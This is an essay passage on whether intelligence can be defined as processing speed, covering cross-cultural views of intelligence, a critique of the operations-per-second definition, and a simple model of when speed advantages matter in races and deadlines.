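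In the 1970s, the psychologist Mallory Wober asked people in Uganda which qualities they associated with intelligence. Villagers tended to connect it with being slow and careful, while more Westernised Ugandans connected it with speed. This is good evidence that the meaning of "intelligent" varies between cultures, but it isn't evidence of how quickly the villagers themselves solved problems.

Cultures can define intelligence differently, but whether quick people reason better is an empirical question. In some of the studies Borter and colleagues reviewed, quicker people did better on reasoning tests even without a time limit. Culture could still affect the measurements. People who have learned to value care may wait until they are surer before they answer, which would appear as caution in the diffusion model. A difference in average reaction time between Scotland and rural Uganda might therefore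 reflect habits of answering as much as mental speed. Most of the correlations between speed and IQ come from Western countries, so they may not be equally strong elsewhere.

### Operations per second as a definition

The opposite extreme is the view that intelligence is simply the rate at which a system carries out elementary operations. Yudkowsky (1997) replied to Bostrom's question about fast brains that the answer would be yes if intelligence meant exaflops (billions of billions of floating-point operations per second), but no on the definition he preferred.

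One argument for measuring intelligence by processing speed involves two microbes. The first swims forward when it sees blue, which means food, and away when it sees red, which means a predator. The second does the reverse and soon dies. Both process the same amount of information per second, and reversing the second microbe's output would make it behave exactly like the first. On this argument, the two are equally intelligent, and the second lacks only wisdom.

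The example works because the second microbe is wrong every time, so its responses still distinguish food from predators perfectly. A third microbe could ignore the colour and choose its direction at random, using just as many operations per second. Reversing its output would leave it as random as before. Under the definition, it is as intelligent as the other two, although it can't tell food from a predator.

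Under this definition, wasteful programs also count as more intelligent. If two programs give the same answers in the same time, but one uses a thousand times as many operations, that one counts as a thousand times as intelligent. Removing the unnecessary operations would lower its measured intelligence. Operations per second are a useful measure of a computer's capacity, but they don't measure what a program does with that capacity.

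### Where speed is not arbitrary

Speed has a clear meaning when the same program runs at two speeds. GPT-5.6 Sol is up to 14 times as fast on Ultrafast as on Standard, and the choice of unit doesn't matter because both versions take the same steps. Measuring how much sooner the faster version finishes doesn't require deciding whether it is more intelligent. Hutter considers that question for two programs with identical behaviour and concludes that the boundary between speed and intelligence isn't easy to draw.

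A deadline makes speed valuable as well as meaningful. On the imaginary ten-problem exam, a tenfold speed-up would give the genius nine extra correct answers by the end of the first hour, but none by the end of the tenth. But the deadline has to come from the situation. If an examiner adds a time limit for convenience, speed can matter on the test even when it wouldn't matter in the work the test is supposed to predict.

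Rivals in the same world create deadlines for each other. Suppose that two programs look for the same security flaw, one to repair it and the other to exploit it, and that each attempt has the same small chance of success. If one program makes attempts *s* times as fast as the other, its chance of finding the flaw first is

s ÷ (s + 1)

With a 14-fold advantage, that is 93%. If the slower program chooses its attempts better, so that each is *q* times as likely to succeed, the faster one's chance becomes

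s ÷ (s + q)

and the race is even when *q* also equals 14. Here speed and quality have an exact exchange rate, because only finding the flaw first counts.

Only speed relative to everything else matters in such a contest. Hutter points out that if an agent and its environment both speed up by the same factor, and no outside clock is available, nothing changes. Vinge's prisoner would gain nothing from thinking a million times as fast if the jailers sped up by the same factor.

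Hutter adds that if an agent speeds up but its environment doesn't, the agent has more time to think about each observation but receives fewer observations per hour of its own thinking. In a market where prices change once a second, a trader whose mind ran a thousand times as fast as a person's would have about 17 minutes to consider each price. A rival ten times faster still would have almost three hours to study the same price.
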